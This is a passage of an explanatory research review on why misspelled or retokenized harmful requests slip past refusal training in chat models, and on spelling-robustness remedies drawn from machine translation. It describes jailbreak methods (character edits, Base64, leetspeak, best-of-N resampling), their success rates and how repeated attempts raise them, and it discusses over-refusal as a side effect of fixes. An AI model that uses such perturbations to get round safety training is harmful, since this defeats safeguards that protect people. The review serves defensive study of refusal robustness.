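# Does tokenization explain why misspelled requests get past refusal training?

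## What a misspelling changes, and what refusal training covers

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Its developers have trained it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. A model that declines a harmful request in standard English will sometimes give an on-topic answer if someone changes a few letters, even though the request is still readable. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) found that eight random letter substitutions raised the share of unsafe replies from the open model OLMo-2-7B from zero to 19.5 percent.

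One possible explanation is the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads. A changed letter can make it cut a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. If that is the cause, remedies may already exist, because machine translation researchers have dealt with spelling noise by varying the cuts during training, training on misspelled text, or building models that read raw bytes. Which of these remedies carry over to refusal depends a good deal on the cause.

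### How a tokenizer cuts a word

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, or subwords, rather than letters. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually a whole word or a frequent piece of one. Most current models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, which left out many names and compounds. BPE keeps frequent words whole and splits the rest into smaller units that are in the vocabulary.

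The method first learns a list of merges from a training text. A program writes every word as a sequence of letters, counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol and records the join. Then it counts again, and it goes on until the list reaches a length that the developer has chosen. To cut a new word, the tokenizer starts from single letters and applies the recorded merges in the order in which it learned them. (Many current tokenizers start from bytes instead, which for plain English letters comes to the same thing.)

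Suppose the list has five merges: a+r, d+e, de+n, g+ar and gar+den. The tokenizer then processes "garden" and the misspelling "gardne" as follows.

| Merge | "garden" | "gardne" |
|---|---|---|
| start | g, a, r, d, e, n | g, a, r, d, n, e |
| a+r | g, ar, d, e, n | g, ar, d, n, e |
| d+e | g, ar, de, n | no change |
| de+n | g, ar, den | no change |
| g+ar | gar, den | gar, d, n, e |
| gar+den | garden | no change |

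Swapping the last two letters of "garden" removes the pair d+e. Without "de" the tokenizer cannot build "den", and without "den" it cannot build "garden", so a single swap blocks three merges and the model receives four tokens instead of one. A model stores a separate learned vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and nothing in the design ties the vector for "garden" to the vectors for "gar", "d", "n" and "e". The model has to put the word back together, and models are fairly good at this. Wolf and colleagues summarize earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues (2025), who found that the first few layers of a model gather the pieces of a word at the position of the last piece, and that the network then produces a vector close to the one the whole word would have had.

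BPE yields exactly one token sequence for any text, the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary permits others. The tokens [gar, den] also spell "garden", and so do [g, ar, den] and the six single letters. This tiny vocabulary allows ten such sequences, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding as many-to-one and encoding as ordinarily deterministic. The canonical tokenization doesn't have to look natural. For example, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 splits "penguin" into [p, enguin], although [peng, uin] also spells the word (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*).

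Someone who can give tokens to a model directly, without using its tokenizer, can supply [gar, den] where the tokenizer would have produced [garden]. This is called retokenization, which means representing exactly the same text with a different valid token sequence. Retokenization and the misspelling "gardne" both change where the word is split, and this shared effect is called resegmentation.

A letter can also change without changing where the tokenizer splits the text. If we add the merges h+ar and har+den, in that order, to the end of the list, the tokenizer turns "harden" into one token, just as it does "garden". Changing the g in "garden" to an h then replaces one whole-word token with another.

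### What refusal training covers

Developers first train a model on an enormous and varied body of text, called pretraining, and then teach it how to behave. Refusal training is part of the later stage. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a structural analysis of safety tuning, names the two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with the desired replies, which in this case are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns from people's preferences among its answers.

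The later stage uses far less data than pretraining, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, drew a consequence from this that underlies most later work. A model picks up abilities from pretraining on kinds of input that its refusal training never touched. Given such an input, it can follow the request, but nothing has taught it to decline. They called this mismatched generalization. (They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. A misspelled request adds no instruction of that kind, so the idea has less to offer here.)

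Mismatched generalization does harm only when the model understands an input that refusal training missed. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns any text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. On 32 harmful requests in Base64, with the answer also requested in Base64, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 34 percent and refused the rest. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an on-topic answer to only 3 percent. That low rate reflects its inability to read the encoding more than its safety training, since 91 percent of its replies were neither refusals nor on-topic answers.

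These models date from 2023, so most of these rates are only of historical interest. The leetspeak result is still relevant because leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, is the closest thing in that study to a misspelling. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 9 percent of the 32 requests in leetspeak (about three) and 3 percent of them in unaltered text (about one). Claude v1.3 gave none in leetspeak. A single mild alteration did not reliably defeat refusal even in these older models.

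Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the companies' models, so their evidence for the mechanism was indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the idea in terms of overfitting, with safety training fitting a model to the patterns in a limited set of data. Misspellings seem to fit this explanation. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) observe that people write "dezain" for "design" in text messages and on forums. Pretraining text is full of such spellings, while safety training data typically uses standard ones.

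### Three explanations

Mismatched generalization doesn't explain which feature of a misspelled request keeps refusal training from covering it. The cause could be the tokens or any kind of unfamiliarity. Misspelling may also work mostly because it gives the user another try.

The **segmentation explanation** holds that refusal fails because misspelling cuts words into unfamiliar tokens. Li, Liu and Wu (2026) state it most clearly in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*: BPE breaks the words that matter for safety into fragments, and the public training sets they surveyed contain no deliberately fragmented requests. Geh and colleagues similarly argue that safety training makes harmful answers less likely only for tokenizations close to the canonical one. On this view, refusal depends on the whole-word token, so a model can work out what a fragmented word means and still fail to refuse.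 If so, splitting a sensitive word should weaken refusal more than splitting a harmless one in the same sentence. Training on varied segmentations should help, and a byte-level model should largely escape the problem because it has no subword vocabulary.

According to the **coverage explanation**, refusal fails on any kind of input missing from refusal training, including broken-up words. A model should then also fail on requests in ordinary tokens if their form is unusual enough. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports something similar without misspellings. It finds that refusal in aligned models depends partly on whether a request is phrased as a command, and that more varied syntax in the safety data reduces this dependence. The coverage explanation gives less reason to expect byte-level models to help. If their refusal training contained only clean spelling, misspelled requests would still fall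 outside it. Adding harmful requests of the missing kind, paired with refusals, to the training data should help, but adding misspelled recipes and homework questions might do little.

The **repeated-trial explanation** starts from the fact that chat models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can get a refusal on one occasion and an answer on another. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

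1 − (1 − p)^K.

A request that gets through once in a thousand times has about a 10 percent chance of doing so within 100 attempts, and is almost certain to within 10,000. The evidence for this explanation comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, in which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. They attribute their success to the added variety of inputs, not to any special property of a particular edit. When they resampled prompts that had worked, only about 20 percent of the new replies were harmful. If this explanation is right, the number of attempts should matter much more than the type of edit. Its strongest form implies that resending the unaltered request would work just as well. A weaker form allows that edits make the chance of getting through vary more, so that some versions are more likely to succeed.

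These explanations overlap. One can treat segmentation as a special case of coverage. The disagreement is then about whether tokenization is the bottleneck or whether fixing it would just leave other gaps in the training data. Repeated trials can contribute in either case, since a higher failure probability per attempt (p) and a larger number of attempts (K) both raise the chance of an eventual failure.

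### Separating the text from the tokens

The garden examples show that a text and its segmentation can vary independently. Wolf and colleagues observe the same of attacks on models. Some attacks search for new strings and tokenize them normally, while others keep the string and change only its tokens. Every experiment on the subject fits in a grid defined by whether the text changes and whether the segmentation changes.

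| | Segmentation unchanged | Segmentation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Text unchanged** | the original request: "garden" as [garden] | retokenization: "garden" as [gar, den] |
| **Text changed** | a whole-word swap or a rewording: "harden" as [harden] | an ordinary misspelling: "gardne" as [gar, d, n, e] |

An ordinary misspelling changes both the text and the tokens, and the resulting request probably resembles nothing in the refusal training. An experimenter who tries several spellings also makes several attempts. The changed tokens, the gap in training, and the repeated attempts are each a reason to expect refusal to fail sometimes. An experiment that only misspells requests and counts the harmful answers can't distinguish between these three explanations, however large it is.

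Retokenization, which splits the same text into different tokens, tests the segmentation explanation. If models still refused retokenized requests, it would be hard to blame segmentation for the failures on misspelled ones. If refusal fails, changing the segmentation is enough to cause a failure, which supports the segmentation explanation. But the coverage explanation survives too, because refusal training contains only canonical tokens and so doesn't cover retokenized requests either. Results for retokenized text also don't automatically carry over to misspelled text. The sequence [gar, d, n, e] is canonical because the tokenizer produces it for "gardne", and a model may well have seen it in pretraining wherever someone mistyped "garden". The tokenizer never produces [gar, den], so that sequence is less familiar to a model even though the word is spelled correctly. Wolf and colleagues cite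 a conjecture by Zheng and colleagues (2025) that models read non-canonical tokens as if they were misspelled text, which would make the two cases more alike if it is right.

The bottom left corner, where the wording changes but the words remain whole tokens, separates the two explanations, because only the coverage explanation gives a reason for refusal to fail there. True misspellings seldom fall in this corner. A typo that produces another whole-word token usually produces a different word, as "harden" shows, and a request whose meaning has changed can't test either explanation. Researchers have to use synonyms, changes of grammatical form and other rewordings instead, so the comparison with misspelling is never exact.

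Repeated trials can occur in any corner, including the top left. To see how much they contribute, an experimenter has to make the same number of attempts in each condition, or send the unaltered request as often as the altered one.

### Measuring refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an answer that a stated judge rates as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because most studies count requests rather than attempts. One study may send each request once, while another may send it hundreds of times and record a success if any reply is harmful. If each attempt has just a 1 percent chance of success, the second study's rate reaches 98 percent with 392 attempts per request, the number used in one published comparison.

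An average single-attempt rate can also hide how often a model fails over repeated attempts. For example, two models might each give a harmful answer in 10 percent of single attempts. If the first always answers one request in ten and never answers the rest, then after 50 attempts per request it has still answered only 10 percent of them. If the second has a 10 percent chance of answering any request on each attempt, it will have answered more than 99 percent of them at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 chat models. At most settings of the randomness in word choice, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20 percent, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the randomness increased. An edit could likewise spread small chances of failure over many requests without changing the single-attempt average.

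Then there is the judge, which may be a person, a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model. Judges make mistakes in both directions. If a model truly gives harmful answers to a share α of requests, the rate an experimenter should expect to measure is

(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)),

where the true-positive rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and the false-positive rate is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. Misspelling can change the false-positive rate by itself. Suppose, to take invented figures, that no reply is ever harmful, but that misspelled requests confuse the model into rambling, and that the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of clear refusals and 15 percent of rambles. The experiment will report that misspelling raised attack success from 2 to 15 percent. Repetition makes matters worse,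 since a judge that errs once in a thousand replies will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless replies about 63 percent of the time. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged reply by hand.

Other researchers tried to keep confused replies out of the count. Wei and colleagues labelled their results by hand, with a separate category for replies that were neither refusals nor on topic. Geh and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a scoring method that gives credit for answering the harmful question, not merely for failing to refuse it. Aswal and Jaiswal scored success and relevance separately. For relevance, they showed the judge the plain English version of the request so that the misspelling would not confuse it. This precaution is sensible, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) lists obfuscated inputs among the known ways to mislead language-model judges.

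*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested smaller models, concludes that a reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Li and colleagues scored their results with three judges and found that absolute levels varied by up to 18 percentage points between judges, while the ranking of conditions stayed stable. Comparisons within one study, under one judge, are therefore more reliable than comparisons across studies, but even within a study the judge may treat clean and misspelled requests differently.

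A model can also get a low attack success rate by declining everything, so anyone who claims to have repaired refusal needs to measure over-refusal, which is how often the model declines harmless requests. When the repair targets misspellings, some of those harmless requests should be misspelled. Otherwise, a model that declines every misspelled request would look like a success. Wolf and colleagues' tests include 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which are harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Before they modified OLMo-2-7B, it declined 6.5 percent of these prompts.

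## Spelling noise in machine translation and its remedies

Researchers in machine translation studied misspellings several years before the work on refusal. Their systems were neural networks trained on sentences paired with their translations, and they often produced garbled translations of misspelled sentences. The experiments offer remedies and also evidence about the cause, because some of the systems read single letters and had no subword vocabulary that could have caused the errors.

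### How much misspelling hurt translation

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested three systems on translating TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. The first, Nematus, used BPE. The second, char2char, read and wrote single characters. The third, charCNN, kept words as units but built each source word's vector from its letters, using a small network that detects patterns in windows of six characters.

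They made four kinds of synthetic noise: swapping two neighbouring letters in a word, scrambling all its letters, scrambling all but the first and last, and replacing one letter with one from an adjacent key. Each method altered every word that was long enough for it. For natural noise, they collected real mistakes, mainly from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners, and inserted one wherever their list had an entry for the word. This changed about 40 percent of the German words.

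They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The German results follow.

| System | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard slips | Scrambled words | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus (BPE) | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| char2char (characters) | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
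| charCNN (words built from letters) | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |

The BPE system did worst on swaps and keyboard slips, as one would expect if unfamiliar tokens cause some of the errors. But the other two systems, which had no subwords on the source side, also collapsed. One keyboard slip per word lowered char2char's score by about 90 percent. Training on clean data was apparently enough to make a system brittle, whatever input units it used. The noise was heavy, but a German speaker who had never seen the scrambled example passage translated it without trouble.

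### Training on misspelled text

The most direct remedy is to put misspellings in the training data. A developer misspells the source sentence but keeps the correct translation, so that the system learns to give the same output for both spellings. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN models this way, each on one kind of noise, and tested each model on every kind. These are the BLEU scores for French.

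| Training text | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard slips | Scrambled words | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 16.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.5 | 3.1 | 39.7 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.5 | 10.6 | 38.9 | 1.1 | 16.9 |
| Real mistakes | 28.8 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and real, mixed | 37.0 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 31.8 |

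Each model recovered most of its clean score on the kind of noise it was trained on, but very little of this improvement carried over to other kinds. The model trained on scrambled words also handled swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling, but it did worse on keyboard slips than a model trained only on clean text. None of the synthetic noises helped with real mistakes. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German mistakes and found that 34 percent came from the sound of the word (such as "Tud" for "Tut") and 32 percent were missing letters. Their synthetic noise imitated neither. The model trained on a mixture of noises did well on everything, but lost about five and a half points on clean text.

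This pattern resembles the one that the coverage explanation predicts for refusal failures. The charCNN model had no subword vocabulary on the source side, yet it coped only with the kinds of noise in its training data.

Training on synthetic noise can help with real mistakes if the noise is better designed. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, left each word unchanged with a probability of 60 percent and deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped a letter with a probability of 10 percent each. They drew new errors on every pass through the data. Their system also read words letter by letter, and they tested it only on real mistakes.

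When 39 percent of the German words contained mistakes, the score of a system trained on clean text fell from 34.2 BLEU to 12.5. Noisy training raised that score to 23.3, recovering half of the loss, but lowered the score on clean text by 0.7 points. It recovered less in French (28 percent of the loss) and Czech (21 percent). At a more realistic error rate, with mistakes in about a tenth of the German words, noisy training raised the score from 27.9 to 31.3.

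Deletions mattered most. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed them from the mixture, the score on heavily misspelled German dropped from 23.3 to 15.0, whereas removing swaps made almost no difference. This probably explains why their results disagreed with those of Belinkov and Bisk, who used neither deletions nor insertions.

The method didn't help with informal writing. On Reddit posts, noisy training raised the score by half a point in one translation direction and lowered it by half a point in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts contain slang, new names and clipped forms, but few ordinary typos. The clipped form "catho" is many edits away from "catholique", and "dezain" is three edits away from "design", so one random edit per word would produce neither.

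### Varying where words are cut

Subword regularization varies how a word is split into tokens without changing its spelling. The same word appears in different segmentations during training, so the system has to learn what the pieces mean as well as the whole word.

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, introduced the method with a new tokenizer to replace BPE. This tokenizer gives every subword a probability p and treats subwords as independent, so the probability of a token sequence x = (x₁, …, x_M) is a product:

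P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M).

In ordinary use, the tokenizer picks the most probable token sequence for a text. For training, it draws one at random from a set of candidates, with chances proportional to P(x)^α, where P(x) is the candidate's probability. A lower α makes the chances more even. Suppose, with invented figures, that "garden" has a probability of 0.001 as one token, and that "gar" and "den" have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.01. The pair then has a probability of 0.00002, so the whole word is 50 times as probable. If these are the only two candidates, the tokenizer draws the pair 2 percent of the time when α is 1, 31 percent when α is 0.2, and half the time when α is 0.

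Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the correct translations the highest probability, with one fixed token sequence for each text. Kudo replaced the fixed sequences with an average over possible ones:

L(θ) = Σ E[log P(y | x; θ)], where x is drawn from P(x | X) and y from P(y | Y).

Here X and Y are a source text and its translation, x and y are token sequences that spell them, E is the average over the random draws, and the sum runs over all sentence pairs. There are too many sequences to compute this average exactly, so the program draws one sequence for each text every time the pair comes up. Over many passes, this approximates the average.

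Kudo reported gains of about 1 to 2 BLEU points in most language pairs, with larger gains on small datasets. Gains were larger still on text unlike the training data. For example, a German-to-English system rose from 22.7 to 32.7 on patents. Kudo did not test misspellings, but one of the experiments amounts to retokenization. Kudo had the trained systems translate from each of the 64 most probable segmentations of a sentence, then kept the best-scoring translation. An English-to-German system trained on only one segmentation per text fell from 24.5 to 22.7, while one trained on varied segmentations stayed at 25.0. Some other language pairs showed no such drop, so unfamiliar tokens hurt translation only in some cases.

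Most developers already used BPE, so a method that required a different tokenizer was inconvenient. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, got the same kind of variation from BPE's own merge list. The tokenizer starts from single letters and lists every merge that is currently possible. It removes each merge from the list with probability p, applies the remaining merge that it learned earliest, and makes a new list. It stops when no merges are left after the removals. With p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 every word stays in single letters.

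The merge list for "garden" was a+r, d+e, de+n, g+ar and gar+den, in that order. One possible run goes like this.

| Pieces so far | Possible merges | Struck off | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, a, r, d, e, n | a+r, d+e | none | a+r |
| g, ar, d, e, n | d+e, g+ar | none | d+e |
| g, ar, de, n | de+n, g+ar | de+n | g+ar |
| gar, de, n | de+n | none | de+n |
| gar, den | gar+den | gar+den | none, so it stops |

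The tokenizer could apply the merge de+n after skipping it earlier because it randomly chooses which merges to skip at every step. At the usual setting of p = 0.1, this merge list keeps "garden" whole 78 percent of the time. It produces [gar, den] about 9 percent of the time and [g, ar, den] about 8 percent, and the other seven segmentations share the remaining 5 percent. The model therefore learns that "gar" can be the start of "garden", which should help when it encounters "gardne" as [gar, d, n, e]. But the method doesn't change the spelling, so it never shows the model the n before the e.

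Provilkov and colleagues used the random cuts only in training and ordinary BPE afterwards. They then misspelled each word in the test sentences with 10 percent probability. An English-to-German system with ordinary BPE fell from 27.4 to 24.5 BLEU, while one with BPE-dropout fell from 28.0 to 26.0. Across their four comparisons, the drop in BLEU was 28 to 44 percent smaller with BPE-dropout, even though none of these systems was trained on misspellings.

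This is the best evidence from translation for the segmentation explanation. Varying the tokens in training, without changing the spelling, removed a good part of the damage that misspelling does, but more than half of the damage remained in every comparison. The value of p also matters. When it was high, the systems trained on something close to single letters and could not translate at all when the test used whole-word tokens.

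*MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) adapted the idea to WordPiece, the tokenizer of the language model BERT, and reported gains in text classification, which is closer than translation to deciding whether to refuse.

### Reading characters or bytes

Another option is to do without subwords. A character-level system splits "garden" and "gardne" into six characters each, and the two sequences differ in two positions, whereas the BPE tokenizer above produces one token for the first and four for the second.

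The systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested were small by later standards. In *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021) trained larger ones on 66 million human-translated sentence pairs and about 50 million machine-made ones. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures overlap in character sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulated typos and spelling errors lowered the score of an English-to-Czech system with BPE from 0.585 to 0.436. The score of their best character-based system fell about half as much, from 0.568 to 0.497. The German results were similar. Robustness to noise was the only consistent advantage they found in the character-based systems, which translated clean news text slightly worse and handled unfamiliar subject matter no better.

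The main drawback of character systems is the length of their sequences. In English, a subword from a vocabulary of 16,000 stands for about four characters, so a character system reads a sequence about four times as long. Attention is the step in which a network relates each position in a text to the others, and *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* (2016), the source of char2char, points out that the computation it requires grows with the square of the sentence length. A sequence four times as long therefore needs about sixteen times as many comparisons. The overall slowdown is smaller because attention is only part of the work, and Libovický and colleagues put it at roughly fivefold. They also read 145 descriptions of systems that research groups had entered in an annual translation competition between 2018 and 2020, and only two used characters.

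Pretraining strengthened the case for small units. Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, compared ByT5, a byte-level model, with mT5, its subword counterpart, after further training on translation. ByT5 scored higher on a variant of chrF at every amount of training data, and the gap was widest, at up to 10 points out of 100, with only 400 sentence pairs. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, the two were about level at larger data sizes. ByT5 was also better with strings it could not have memorized. After Edman and colleagues replaced the proper names in a test set with random letters, ByT5 copied 91 percent of them correctly and mT5 25 percent, again with 400 training pairs. But ByT5 took four to five times as long to train on translation and five to six times as long to translate.

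The original *ByT5* paper (2021) reported that pretraining took about a third longer and listed robustness to noise as a benefit. Researchers are still interested in byte-level models for languages with little training data, as in *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026).

### Large models became robust without the remedies

By 2024, much translation had moved to large multilingual models and general language models. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested whether these models still needed special treatment for spelling noise. They compared small OPUS models, each built for one language pair, with NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages, and two language models, Tower and GPT-3.5. They added typing errors to 10 to 100 percent of the words and fitted a line to the falling COMET scores to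 estimate how many points each model would lose if every word contained an error.

The table gives their results for English-to-French translation with keyboard slips. The last column shows how many tokens each tokenizer used per English word, first on clean text and then on misspelled text.

| Model | COMET, clean text | Points lost if every word has a slip | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 73.4 | 1.25 → 2.71 |
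| NLLB | 88.1 | 25.1 | 1.40 → 2.20 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 27.1 | 1.42 → 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 8.2 | 1.24 → 2.23 |

The four models translated clean text almost equally well. On misspelled text, the quality of OPUS's translations dropped sharply, while GPT-3.5's dropped about a ninth as much. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody designed this robustness. None of the three open models was trained with a technique meant to produce it, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-3.5.

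GPT-3.5's tokenizer broke up misspelled words almost as badly as the OPUS tokenizer did (last column), but GPT-3.5 still translated them well. Fragmentation alone is therefore not enough to make a model lose a word's meaning. Size alone doesn't explain the difference in robustness either. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the larger one, while M2M, another multilingual model of similar size, did nearly as badly as OPUS. Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

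They also tried correcting the spelling before translation. When at least half the words had errors, a neural spelling corrector raised the OPUS model's score by more than 40 COMET points, and it barely lowered the score on clean text. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the corrector than without it. On Reddit posts, correction lowered every model's average score by at least a point because the corrector changed things that were not mistakes. Belinkov and Bisk also got mixed results with Google's tools. Accepting the first suggestion for each error raised the score on misspelled German from 18.6 to 25.0, still well below the 38.7 for clean text, and lowered the score for Czech.

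Getting better at reading misspelled text can both help and hurt a model's ability to refuse. A model that reads such text easily lacks the accidental protection that GPT-3.5 Turbo had against Base64, so it depends entirely on its refusal training to recognize the request.

Typos still harm large models, though, and they harm other tasks more than translation scores suggest. For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors in 12 languages. It uses each language's keyboard layout, puts errors more often in longer words, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. They tested 18 open Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters.

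One typo per ten words lowered average scores by 4 to 10 percent, depending on the model. Scores held up well on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on mathematical reasoning. Qwen's average on school mathematics problems fell from about 40 to 27 percent at the highest typo rate, seven for every ten words. English was usually among the least affected languages, while Qwen lost 17.5 percent of its score in Bengali at the lowest typo rate. Typos hurt translation from English less than translation into English, probably because the models read misspelled English better than misspelled text in other languages.

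Realistic typos did less harm than random ones. At the highest typo rate, one Gemma model scored 29.7 on translation with MulTypo's errors and 24.2 with errors that ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the realistic kind had already appeared in the model's pretraining data. If so, familiarity matters here as well, and someone trying to confuse a model would do better with errors that people don't normally make.

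Zhao and colleagues also compared each model before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but typos often lowered scores by at least as many points as before tuning. For example, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 percent on the mathematics problems at four typos per ten words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning may increase brittleness, and they are right to hedge, because a model that starts with a higher score has more points to lose, so a larger absolute drop doesn't by itself show greater sensitivity. The safer reading is that instruction tuning adds ability without adding robustness. None of the tests involved refusal, but refusal training belongs to the same late stage of development and also tends to use clean text.

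### Why refusal may not follow translation

Misspellings reduce translation quality gradually. If a system misreads one word in ten, the reader still gets most of the sentence, and a remedy that recovers half of the loss is clearly useful. Refusal is closer to a yes-or-no decision. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model declines a request whenever an internal measure of harmfulness exceeds 0.5, and that misspelling lowers this measure by a tenth of its value. The model still declines a request that drops from 0.90 to 0.81, but it answers one that drops from 0.54 to 0.49. A model can therefore understand misspelled text almost perfectly and still answer harmful requests near the threshold that it would otherwise decline. An average comprehension score doesn't measure how many of these requests there are.

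Translation researchers also test against accidental errors, while refusal has to withstand people who keep trying. Halving the failure rate is a success when errors are random, but it may do little against someone who can make hundreds of attempts. That person can also choose a kind of noise the training left out, and Belinkov and Bisk's results show how much that can matter. Steger and colleagues found a similar weakness in one form of subword regularization. It helped against random segmentations, but when they searched for the most damaging segmentations, it did noticeably worse than sampling more evenly.

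The amount of data could help or hinder these remedies in refusal training. Refusal training uses relatively little data, whereas translation researchers could vary the spelling or segmentation throughout training. But subword regularization and byte-level models both gave their largest gains in translation when data was scarce, so a small training set is not in itself a reason to expect them to fail.

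A more serious difference is that translation training requires a system to learn what misspelled words mean, while refusal training may not. A translation has to carry over nearly every word of its source, so a system can learn to translate "gardne" into German as "Garten" only by working out the intended word. A refusal contains almost nothing of the request, and the same short reply is correct for thousands of different requests, so a model can learn to produce it from cues that have little to do with meaning. If every misspelled request in the training data is harmful, the misspelling is such a cue, and the model may learn to decline anything with a typo in it.

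Translation has no counterpart to this kind of over-refusal, because every source sentence, clean or misspelled, calls for a translation. When training on noisy text harms a translation model, the model scores lower on clean text, but in refusal training the harm might appear only on misspelled harmless requests. Preventing it would probably require adding such requests, paired with ordinary answers, to the training data, and the translation experiments don't show how many would be needed.

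## Random character edits and how often refusal fails

A single misspelled copy of a harmful request seldom changes whether a model refuses, and when it does, it can turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. By trying thousands of differently misspelled copies, researchers in 2024 got each of the eight models they tested to answer at least half of their harmful requests.

### One misspelled request

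David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested how ordinary typos affect a single attempt. They gave three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, each in three versions. One version was clean, one had about three small slips near the end (a neighbouring key, a wrong capital, a missing full stop), and one had a keyboard slip in every second word. The models always output the most probable next token, so any change in their decisions came from the typos, not chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each reply to a misspelled request with the reply to the clean one.

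This gave 294 usable pairs of replies to harmful requests. The decision flipped in 27 of them (9 percent), 12 toward refusal and 15 toward compliance. The flips toward compliance were concentrated in requests where every second word had a typo. David and colleagues give rates for that condition of 20 percent for Llama, 16 percent for Gemma and 8 percent for Qwen. Those rates amount to about 22 flips, more than the 15 toward compliance, so they must include some toward refusal. If that reading is right, only about five flips came from the lightly misspelled requests.

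*Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) tests several open models with typos and paraphrases and reports the same instability. Some of these small changes turned an unsafe answer into a refusal.

On average, a single try with ordinary typos gained almost nothing, with only three more answers in 294 pairs. Heavier noise can do more, as shown by the 19.5 percent that Wolf and colleagues measured with eight random substitutions. But the average matters less to someone who tries repeatedly, because they can keep the new answers and ignore the new refusals that offset them in the average.

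### Twenty-five tries

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, compared scattered character edits with the insertion of a single random string. They took 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 classes of objectionable request, and made 25 random versions of each. For the character edits, they replaced, inserted or deleted characters at random places throughout the request. For the string insertions, they added one unbroken string of random characters at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle. In both cases, the number of characters affected equaled 5 percent of the request's length.

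A fine-tuned language model classified the replies, and Vega and colleagues labelled 1,220 sets of 25 replies by hand to check its accuracy. When a single flagged reply in 25 counted as a success, 16 to 20 percent of the character-edited requests that had failed were wrongly classified as successes. They therefore required two or three flagged replies for character edits, which lowered the false-positive rate to between 5 and 11 percent.

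The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered, averaged over the three variants of each kind of change. In the first three columns of figures, the model always picked the most probable token. In the last two, it sampled its words at random, at a temperature of 1. (Temperature is the setting that controls this randomness, and 0 means none.)

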